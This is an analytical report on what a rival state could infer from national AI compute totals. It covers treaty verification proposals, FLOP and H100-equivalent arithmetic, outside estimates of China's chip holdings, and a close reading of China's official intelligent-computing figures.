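# What rivals can infer about national AI capability from aggregate compute totals

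## National compute totals and the secrets they touch

A national compute total is a single figure for all the artificial-intelligence (AI) computing power a country has, or for all the AI computation it performs in a given period. China's government already publishes such figures. Elsewhere, the idea appears mostly in draft treaties to limit advanced AI, under which each state would have to report its computing power so that the others could check its compliance. A state considering such a treaty has to judge what a rival could infer from the total about matters it would rather keep secret.

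Governments have only begun to discuss this. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). IFP, a Washington think tank, has urged the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals to cap computation or register chips were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage in April 2026, and they relied on technical mechanisms that nobody had yet built to the standard a treaty needs.

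### What the figure counts

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Building and using it consist of huge numbers of multiplications and additions. The unit for that work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. AI developers do most of this work on specialised chips, and Nvidia's H100 has become the usual standard for comparing them.

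Installed capacity is a stock. It measures how many FLOP per second a country's chips could perform if they all ran at full speed. For large fleets, the usual unit is the EFLOPS, which is 10^18 FLOP per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS. (The final S stands for "per second", though some writers use it inconsistently.) Capacity can also be given in H100-equivalents, or H100e. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100e as 989 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format. Sixteen H100s are therefore 16 H100e, or about 0.016 EFLOPS, and one EFLOPS is roughly 1,010 H100e.

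Computation performed is a flow, counted in plain FLOP over a stated period. The two differ as the size of a power station differs from the electricity it generates in a year. Scher and colleagues work out that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. They assume an 8-bit number format, which doubles the chip's peak speed, and chips that reach half of that peak. To get from stock to flow, one multiplies:

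computation performed = capacity × time × utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of peak speed that the chips deliver. A hypothetical country with a million H100e has a 16-bit peak of 989 EFLOPS. If the whole fleet runs all year at 40 percent utilisation, it performs about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP; at 20 percent, the same fleet performs half as much. The number format matters nearly as much as utilisation, and a total published without the format can be off by a factor of two.

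Developers use computation for both training and inference. In training, they adjust a model's parameters by running it over data. In inference, the finished model answers users or carries out tasks. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, and inference takes two FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Writing one answer of 1,000 tokens with that 100-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or about a fifth of a second on one H100 at peak speed. But a service that writes a billion such answers a day uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, as much as the training run.

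A flow total adds these together. A stock total does not separate them either, because most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research notes. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that favours a halt to frontier AI; Scher and colleagues work there.) Training and inference also overlap in practice, since part of training now has the model write answers, which is inference, and learn from their scores.

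### Why an agreement would want a total

AI development depends on chips, data and algorithms. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues for building verification around chips because they are the only physical one of the three, and so easier to control. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they propose limiting computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

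Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states in a halt that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits would do little unless the parties knew where the chips were, so each state would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100e in a declared facility and, within 120 days, hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days.

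The draft does not require a national total, but anyone who holds the register can calculate one that omits only the clusters too small to declare. Many other proposals work the same way. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which seven include a register of chip locations and five include reporting of compute use. According to the paper, most existing capacity would come under control through declarations that states make on joining, and searches for hidden facilities would cover what the declarations left out. Four of the eight proposals set numerical thresholds, some in FLOP and some in FLOP per second, so an agreement could produce a flow total, a stock total or both.

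Verifiers can also use a compute total to check compliance with an international AI agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called "compute accounting". Inspectors establish how many chips there are, data centres record what the chips did, and verifiers check the records, partly by rerunning some of the declared work. The data centre then tries to show that, after subtracting the work accounted for from the total, too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

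How well a single national total can reveal a forbidden training run depends heavily on the threshold. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 H100-hours. The imaginary country with a million H100e has 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, so the run would use about 0.003 percent of them, far less than any plausible error in national accounts. At 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the run would use about 3 percent, and a careful national account might begin to show it. A strict limit therefore needs facility-by-facility registers and inspections. A national total alone suits a loose limit or an early stage of diplomacy. Scher and colleagues would approach their own proposed halt in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

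Nobody in this literature expects a state's own figure to reassure a rival by itself. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats reporting by AI developers as no substitute for outside verification, and Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguish checks on where chips are, on who holds or rents them and on what they are used for, and suggest that such checks could help monitor future international agreements. Even an honest national total bears only on the first of these, and it doesn't show where in the country the chips are.

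### Three secrets

Harack and colleagues call the central political difficulty a trade-off between transparency and security, because a state that discloses information to prove its compliance may also reveal secrets. A compute total may expose three things.

One secret that a national compute total could help reveal is how good the country's best models are. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests of public products miss large non-public deployments, including cyberattack operations. Rivals need indirect evidence to judge a model that no outsider can test, and MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability.

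Another secret that compute totals bear on is when better models will arrive. In 2025, Scher and colleagues guessed that a unilateral American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If a lead is that small, a rival would benefit from dating the next large training run to within a quarter, even without knowing how the model will turn out.

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). Counting chips could not verify this commitment. Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a limited degree even after five years of serious effort, largely because states guard these systems so closely. Including the armed forces' chips in a national compute total would reveal some information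 about them, but excluding them would give every party a lawful place to put chips it does not want to declare.

### Owning compute and using it

Baker and colleagues give the most direct assessment in this literature of how sensitive such declarations are. They judge that declaring ownership of large clusters is less sensitive than declaring how the clusters are used. Their scheme would have companies and cloud providers declare both. A full declaration of use would contain the models themselves, the training code and the data, which are an AI company's core property and would directly benefit anyone who obtained them. A declaration of ownership describes data centres, which is of less direct help to a competitor.

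Baker and colleagues consider the risk that an adversary could use ownership declarations to pick military targets. They answer that deterrence and shielding could reduce this risk, and that a similar one did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They add that a state that is still worried could protect its ownership declarations with the same confidential-computing methods they propose for declarations of use.

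This seems right about the risk of targeting. A total of installed capacity is an ownership declaration without the addresses, so by the same reasoning it should be even less sensitive. But the nuclear precedent has no bearing on whether a count of machines helps a rival estimate how capable the AI systems built with them are.

A total of computation performed also fits neither category well. It describes use, but it contains no model, code or data, and could be as harmless as an annual electricity figure. If it is published alongside a stock total, however, anyone can divide one by the other to calculate the average utilisation of the whole fleet.

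### The analyst's chain of inference

Before a country declares its compute total, a rival's analyst already has a prior estimate of it, with some degree of uncertainty. Harack and colleagues expect states to be able to see the broad outlines of each other's investment in computing and power supply without cooperation, but not to know reliably what the machines compute. The declared total then either narrows the prior estimate or leaves it about the same.

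The analyst first uses the total to try to estimate the largest training run the country has carried out or could carry out. That estimate depends on allocation, which is how the country divides its computing power among developers, training runs, experiments, serving users and other work. The analyst can then guess how good the model is from the size of the run, using a scaling law, a fitted formula relating a model's performance to the compute used to train it. This also requires some idea of compute efficiency, or how much performance the developer gets from a given amount of training compute. The analyst can also use a series of totals to estimate a rate of growth, and from that a timetable.

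Errors in each estimate carry over to the next, and at each step the analyst must add a fact that the total does not contain. Some of those facts are public and harmless individually, but combining them can still disclose a secret, which is known as the mosaic effect. The analyst estimates the military share last because it depends on all the other estimates. This means subtracting every identifiable use from the total and looking for military use in what is left, the residual.

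## Establishing what a rival already knows about national compute

Outsiders have worked harder to estimate China's total compute than any other country's, because the success of American export controls on chips depends on how much computing power China still obtains. The most complete attempt is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in 2026. In one, Aqib Zakaria adds up the chips that Chinese organisations have bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented abroad, and arrives at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips.

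| Part of the total | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

Like most analysts who count chips, Zakaria converts them to H100 equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses 16-bit speed.

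### Legal sales

Nvidia and AMD, which sold China most of its foreign AI chips, are publicly listed American companies and report their sales. Nvidia also designed the A800, H800 and H20 specifically for China, to stay within American limits on speed and networking, so nearly every one it sold went to a Chinese customer. Zakaria counts about 1.5 million H20s, which add up to only 224,000 H100e because Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to about 15 percent of the H200's. Zakaria has to guess how many of the older A100s went to China, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide until the United States restricted it in October 2022.

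Many of his figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the inputs to AI. Its *AI Chip Sales* covers the five largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and warns that delivered chips may take time to come online.

Company accounts are a poor guide to the location of chips sold worldwide. Nvidia reports revenue by billing address, and about 22 percent of it comes from Singapore. But more than 99 percent of the equipment billed there went elsewhere, according to an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("Risks are rising for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian computing power").

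### Chips made in China

Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 701,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100e in Zakaria's estimate, and nine smaller firms account for the rest. He considers the domestic figure more certain than those for smuggling and rental because company reports give shipment numbers.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Epoch AI later put the year's output at 800,000. The two figures may cover different sets of chips. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described the official figure as what Huawei could manufacture "indigenously". Epoch's figure includes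 chips that Huawei built with stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts, such as processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. It is unclear how much of the fourfold gap this explains.

Forecasts for 2026 are no closer together. Epoch estimates how many chips Huawei could make with each source of high-speed memory, the part it has most trouble getting, and reaches a total of 1.5 million, or 880,000 H100e. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an IFP estimate equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, a recent Nvidia chip. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100e, the ratio ChinaTalk uses for the similar B200, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. Epoch's figure is two to six times as high.

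Kessler's number covers one company in one year. No official American estimate of China's total compute appears to be public. In its 2025 letter, the Select Committee proposed that the intelligence agencies assess China's chip capacity every year, partly so that the Commerce Department could estimate the country's aggregate compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data in a research note and warned readers to treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. A classified estimate may be better, and Zakaria hopes that one exists.

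### Smuggled chips

Smugglers don't publish records, so analysts extrapolate from known cases. Zakaria starts from a working paper by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2025). It estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. Zakaria's own simulation for 2025 initially gave a median of 240,000 H100e. He raised it by 30 percent, to 312,000, because of a single criminal case, in which American prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

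Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. On the export side, it starts with the roughly 282,000 H100e of diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and scales the result up for undetected cases. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of dealers in banned chips (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

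Much of that width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found 25 percent of diverted chips, but allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch's estimate overlaps with Zakaria's, which is mildly reassuring, but this isn't independent confirmation because Epoch's dealer model also borrows from the CNAS paper.

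Two cases, Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e on Epoch's list. The Megaspeed case is disputed. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and that in late 2025 Nvidia's auditors could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. In December 2026, senators asked Nvidia's chief executive how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire (2026) calls his answers "evasive and noncommittal" in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

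The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much larger total, estimating that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts (Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*). Grunewald estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would need over 100 megawatts, and Epoch counts them as about 141,000 H100e. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is roughly 2 million H100e, which is above the top of Epoch's range. However, the SemiAnalysis figure dates from December 2026 and may include another year of smuggling.

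### Trade data

Analysts can use customs records to check for smuggling without relying on anyone being caught. Two countries normally record the same trade, one as exports and the other as imports, and a large mismatch suggests that somebody has misdescribed the goods. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A smuggler has a reason to deceive Malaysian customs but less reason to deceive China's, since selling the chips is legal in China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, a plausible amount for one route if the smuggled total is near Epoch's 660,000.

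Nanos and colleagues found a far larger mismatch with Taiwan. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. They explain that China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it shipped the server, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. This difference might also explain part of the Malaysian gap, if some servers made in Malaysia reached China through other countries.

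Nanos and colleagues judge whether such servers contain AI chips by dividing the value of shipments by the number of units. For Indonesia and Malaysia, they get $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far more than an ordinary server costs.

The price test matters because customs codes do not separate AI servers from cheap laptops (Tom's Hardware, *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*). Labels can also be false. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) describes 72 AI servers declared as ordinary computer parts. Chinese procurement records are more specific but cover very little of the trade. In seven months of these records, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips.

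### Rented capacity

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent Nvidia chips legally from a data centre abroad if the owner was not Chinese. Some of these deals are public. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a $1.2 billion contract that gives the Chinese technology company Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips in Japan. That is about 37,500 H100e, less than 4 percent of what Zakaria thinks China rents.

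Zakaria estimated the rest by assigning ranges to the clusters he knew of and adding a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving the American cloud company Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. He also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. He calls this part of the estimate "the mother of all uncertainties".

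*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 22 May 2026) tried to set upper and lower limits instead. For the upper limit, King starts with the 20 million H100e that chip designers sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the chips that leading American AI developers use leaves 11 million. After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers, King concludes that about 9 million are available to rent. The lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from reports of Chinese rentals.

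Outsiders know more than the range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e suggests. China could rent 9 million only if it took everything on the market. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit, which is also within Zakaria's range.

The US government may not have known much more. In August 2026 one of its agencies was still mapping how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips overseas, as Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). But it could find out, because many of the companies renting out the chips are American, and Zakaria argues for requiring them to identify their customers. The US government could eventually have better figures on this part of China's compute than the Chinese government has.

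### Buildings and power

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows one in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in 2023. Epoch inferred that buildings were in use from the coloured smears that spinning cooling-tower fans leave in satellite images, and in one case from cars parked outside. It used the cooling equipment to estimate how much power was available to the computers. It relied on company disclosures for the number and type of chips, and assumed that 76 percent of the racks were full, the reported rate for the area. It concluded that by August 2026 the site held 81,000 H100 equivalents and could supply its computers with 170 megawatts.

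This kind of evidence is good for individual sites, but to account for the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria places inside China, an analyst would need to find more than 20 sites as large as Horinger. Many of the chips are presumably in smaller buildings or share a building with ordinary computers.

A country's total data-centre power capacity is a poor guide to its AI compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count covers more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts in total. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, that would be enough for 11 million H100e, four times Zakaria's total, so most of the capacity must serve other kinds of computing. The ratio also depends on the chip. A megawatt at Horinger runs about 480 H100e of Ascends, but it could run up to 1,400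 H100e of newer Nvidia chips, based on Grunewald's and Epoch's figures for the Supermicro case.

### Counting work instead of chips

In the companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimates how many chips China would need for the AI work it appears to do. He estimates that serving chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems and other users would take 237,000 H100e running around the clock. He assumes the chips for this work are busy only 55 percent of the time, so China would need about 431,000 of them. He adds 128,000 for training, a figure he scales up from the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for one model. This gives a minimum of about 558,000 H100e.

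Corvino then divides by 20 percent, his estimate of the share of Chinese chips in use at any moment. The rest are in transit, waiting for installation, idle between training runs or in reserve. The result is 2.8 million H100e, the same as Zakaria's.

The match is less impressive than it looks. Corvino's last step divides by 20 percent, which multiplies the earlier result by five, and that percentage comes from conversations and common opinion in the field. He considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would give answers from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Any value from about 12 to 30 percent would have put his result inside Zakaria's range.

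He may also have counted idle time twice, because his 558,000 already includes chips waiting between requests and between training runs. The number at work at any moment is closer to 271,000, with 237,000 serving users and an average of about 34,000 in training. Dividing 271,000 by 20 percent gives 1.4 million H100e, which is below Zakaria's range.

Corvino and Zakaria did not compare results until both had finished, so neither adjusted his number to fit the other's. Still, the demand-side estimate does little more than rule out totals many times larger or smaller, so an analyst should not use it to narrow the 1.8 to 4.8 million range.

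### The United States seen from outside

A Chinese analyst estimating the American total has a much easier job. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns the world's leading AI chips to their owners, using financial disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own data on large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That is about 14 million H100e out of a world total of about 20 million. King's estimate for American cloud providers is around 16 million.

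Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e. Most of its chips are TPUs, which it designs itself, and it keeps many of them for its own use, so there are fewer sales to count. Still, Epoch's range for TPUs is only 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, proportionally about as narrow as Zakaria's range for China's legal purchases.

The remaining uncertainty is mostly about what counts as American. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and American companies also operate data centres abroad. Epoch separately estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States. Some of that belongs to foreigners. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners, and Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in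 the United States and use them from abroad. These cases would shift some chips from one country's total to the other's, but the known cases are small compared with 14 million H100e.

### Where the estimates are tight and where they are loose

Outsiders know the American total best, probably to within a few million H100e out of about 15 million. For China, they know legal imports to within a factor of about 1.4 and domestic production to within a factor of about two, although the disagreement over Huawei suggests that two is optimistic. Estimates of rented and smuggled chips are the least certain, and these chips make up about half of Zakaria's total and almost half of Grunewald's.

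But the overall range may be too wide. Zakaria's 1.8 and 4.8 million are almost exactly the sums of the low ends and the high ends of his four estimates. China's total would reach either extreme only if all four were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, a 90 percent range would be closer to 2.2 to 4 million. They probably aren't fully independent, because a Chinese firm that can't rent chips has more reason to smuggle them.

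The definition of the total matters as much as these errors. Epoch's ownership data put Chinese customers' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch also estimates from customs and production records that about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China. Zakaria puts the share at more than an eighth when rented chips are included. A treaty register of chips by location, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would count the roughly one million H100e that China rents in the totals of Malaysia, Japan or other host countries. A rival would therefore compare China's declaration with an estimate of about 1.8 million H100e, not the 2.8 million that includes rented chips.

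The estimates also go out of date quickly. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department barred Chinese firms from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that strict enforcement against rental and smuggling, together with an end to licensed H200 sales, would raise the American lead in 2027 from 6 times Chinese firms' compute to 12 times. A rival that trusted Zakaria's figures in spring 2026 would therefore have to re-estimate the rented compute without knowing how well the rule works.

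## Reading a published total: the figures China releases

China's government now announces a national compute total every few months, which gives analysts a real declaration to practise on. The total measures what officials call "intelligent computing power" (智能算力), the installed capacity of machines intended for AI, so it is a stock rather than a flow.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) put China's intelligent computing capacity at 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025, according to *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025). A vice minister gave a figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of that year at a press conference covered in Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN reported 1,880 EFLOPS for the end of March 2026, and Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*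 (2026) reported 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June.

The National Data Administration (NDA), a separate agency, later announced 2,450 EFLOPS for the end of July, as reported in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026). MIIT then announced 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). The ministry was still quoting that figure on 24 November, according to *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (第一财经, 2026).

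| End of | Official figure (EFLOPS) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | 2.48 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The last column is each total divided by the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 0.989 PFLOPS. For the end of 2025, the total is 1,590 EFLOPS, or 1,590,000 PFLOPS, and dividing by 0.989 gives about 1,608,000 H100e.

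### The number format

That division is only correct if Chinese officials also counted in 16-bit arithmetic. The figures for March, June and July 2026 are labelled FP16, the 16-bit format, but Xinhua's report of the 1,590 EFLOPS gives no format. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) reports that the ministry's June 2026 figure was 177 percent higher than a year earlier. Raising the 2025 figure of 788 EFLOPS by 177 percent gives 2,183, so the ministry evidently treats that figure as comparable with the labelled one, and the end-2025 figure of 1,590 falls between them. If the 1,590 EFLOPS were in 8-bit arithmetic, it would equal only about 800,000 H100e.

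The choice of chip specification could change the total by another factor of two. For many chips, Nvidia advertises a "sparse" peak speed that is twice the ordinary one, but a chip reaches it only when half the numbers in one of the tables it multiplies are zero. The announcements don't show which peak China's statisticians add up.

The official figures for 2024 can badly mislead a reader who misses a change of definition. *China charging ahead in computing power* (China Daily, 2025) reports that MIIT put the country's computing power at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. Taken at face value, the series implies that China's AI capacity grew almost ninefold in the first half of 2025 and nearly eighteenfold over the full year.

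The 90 EFLOPS can't be a full count in 16-bit arithmetic. It would equal about 91,000 H100e, but Zakaria's estimates for ChinaTalk include 217,000 H100e of A100, A800 and H800 chips that Nvidia had legally sold to China by October 2023. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) suggests that the ministry was counting in 32-bit instead. It equates 1 EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Tianhe-2A has a peak speed of about 100 PFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 32-bit, so the comparison works only in 32-bit.

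An H100 is about 15 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and an H20 is about three times as fast. A switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in the published total could therefore explain most of the jump between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2025. This is an inference, but it would also explain why China exceeded its own plan by so much. The 2023 plan aimed for 300 EFLOPS of computing power in 2025, of which 35 percent, or 105 EFLOPS, would be intelligent computing. Officials announced an intelligent computing total 15 times as high for the end of that year.

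### Which machines count

The 2023 plan defines computing power as the sum of general-purpose, intelligent and supercomputing capacity. The 280 EFLOPS for 2024 covers all three, while the figures from 788 onwards cover only intelligent computing. The plan's list of intelligent computing hardware includes graphics processors, chips designed for a single type of task, and chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure, with no minimum speed. The official total may therefore include old or small chips that outsiders leave out. Zakaria's count of Nvidia chips, for example, starts with the A100, released in 2020.

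Adding chips by peak speed also hides differences in what they are good for. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* cautions that a single total is an incomplete measure. The 1.5 million H20s that Zakaria thinks China bought would add only about 220 EFLOPS to the official total. But the H20 has so much memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can fetch data) that he considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving users. The total may instead overstate what Chinese chips can do, because it is uncertain how many of them reach their advertised speed.

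The published total appears to exclude capacity abroad. The 2023 plan encourages Chinese companies to build computing facilities overseas, but the shares of four domestic regions add up to exactly 100 percent of the June 2026 total in IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). The total almost certainly includes idle machines, since the plan defines computing power as what servers can do.

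It is less clear whether the total includes military computers. The bodies that issued the 2023 plan oversee industry, the internet, education, health, banking and state-owned companies, and the plan describes only civilian uses, so the total probably excludes machines in military facilities. But if the armed forces rent capacity in a commercial data centre, the total would include those chips without identifying their use as military.

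MIIT and the NDA may count compute slightly differently. Both gave 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, but if their later figures were on the same basis, China would have added 265 EFLOPS in July 2026 and only 142 in August and September together. Steady growth between MIIT's June and September figures would have put the total at about 2,320 EFLOPS at the end of July, 130 below the NDA's figure. The gap is only 5 or 6 percent, but it equals 130,000 H100e, more than the whole Horinger site that Epoch AI tracked by satellite.

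Some of the discrepancy may come from how the agencies collect their data. According to 高 and 向, the NDA's national monitoring platform covered 1,450 of the 2,450 EFLOPS in July, so the government must have relied on other reports or estimates for the remaining 41 percent.

### What the 71.4 percent measures

Along with the June 2026 total, MIIT released a figure of 71.4 percent, which Xinhua called the "overall utilization rate" of the country's computing facilities. The Chinese term, 上架率, refers to how much of the rack space in data centres has equipment in it. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026) translates it better, as "overall rack utilization rate". An English-speaking analyst reading Xinhua's version could easily mistake the figure for the share of computing capacity in use. The figure also covers computing facilities of every kind, including those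 with no AI chips.

The mistake would greatly change an estimate of how much computation the country performs in a year. At full speed, 2,185 EFLOPS would perform 6.9 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, and 71.4 percent of that is 4.9 × 10^28. If only 20 percent of the chips are working at any moment, as Corvino assumed for ChinaTalk, and they run at 40 percent of their peak speed, the total is about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year, a ninth of the 71.4 percent figure.

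The published total could also include empty rack space. If officials add up what each facility could hold when full, only about 1,560 of the 2,185 EFLOPS would be installed. The plan's definition refers to servers rather than buildings, so this reading is unlikely, but a treaty would need to rule it out explicitly.

### Comparison with the outside estimate

Without the capacity rented abroad, Zakaria's estimate comes to about 1.82 million H100e inside China. The official figure for the end of 2025, 1.61 million, is 12 percent lower. Zakaria used 8-bit speeds, but this should make little difference because most of the chips he counted gain as much speed from 8-bit arithmetic as the H100 does.

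Zakaria does not seem to have used the official number. His article does not mention it, and a reader asked in the comments whether it would change his estimate. Two counts built from different records are unlikely to agree this closely if either is wrong by a factor of three or four.

But an analyst can learn little from the match about where the chips came from. Zakaria's total includes 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips. Without them, his estimate for the country would be 1.37 million H100e, and the official figure would be 18 percent higher than his instead of 12 percent lower. An analyst could fit the official figure to either total, so it doesn't show whether smuggling on that scale happened.

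The two counts also agree much less well for the middle of 2025. By then China had made nearly all of its legal purchases, 463,000 H100e. Adding Zakaria's figure for chips smuggled in 2024 and half of the figure for 2025 brings the foreign total to about 759,000 H100e. The official figure for June 2025 was 797,000, which leaves only 38,000 H100e for Chinese chips. Five of the smaller Chinese chipmakers had shipped about that many by then, which would leave none for Huawei's.

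Many chips may have been waiting for installation in June, or the official count may have missed facilities that it later included. The ministry's figures offer some support for the second explanation. 周 and 赵 report that the September 2026 total was 146 percent higher than a year before, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. The total must then have risen by 536 EFLOPS in the last three months of 2025, more than in any quarter since. A surge in construction could also explain that rise, but if officials were widening their coverage, the close match at the end of the year was partly luck.

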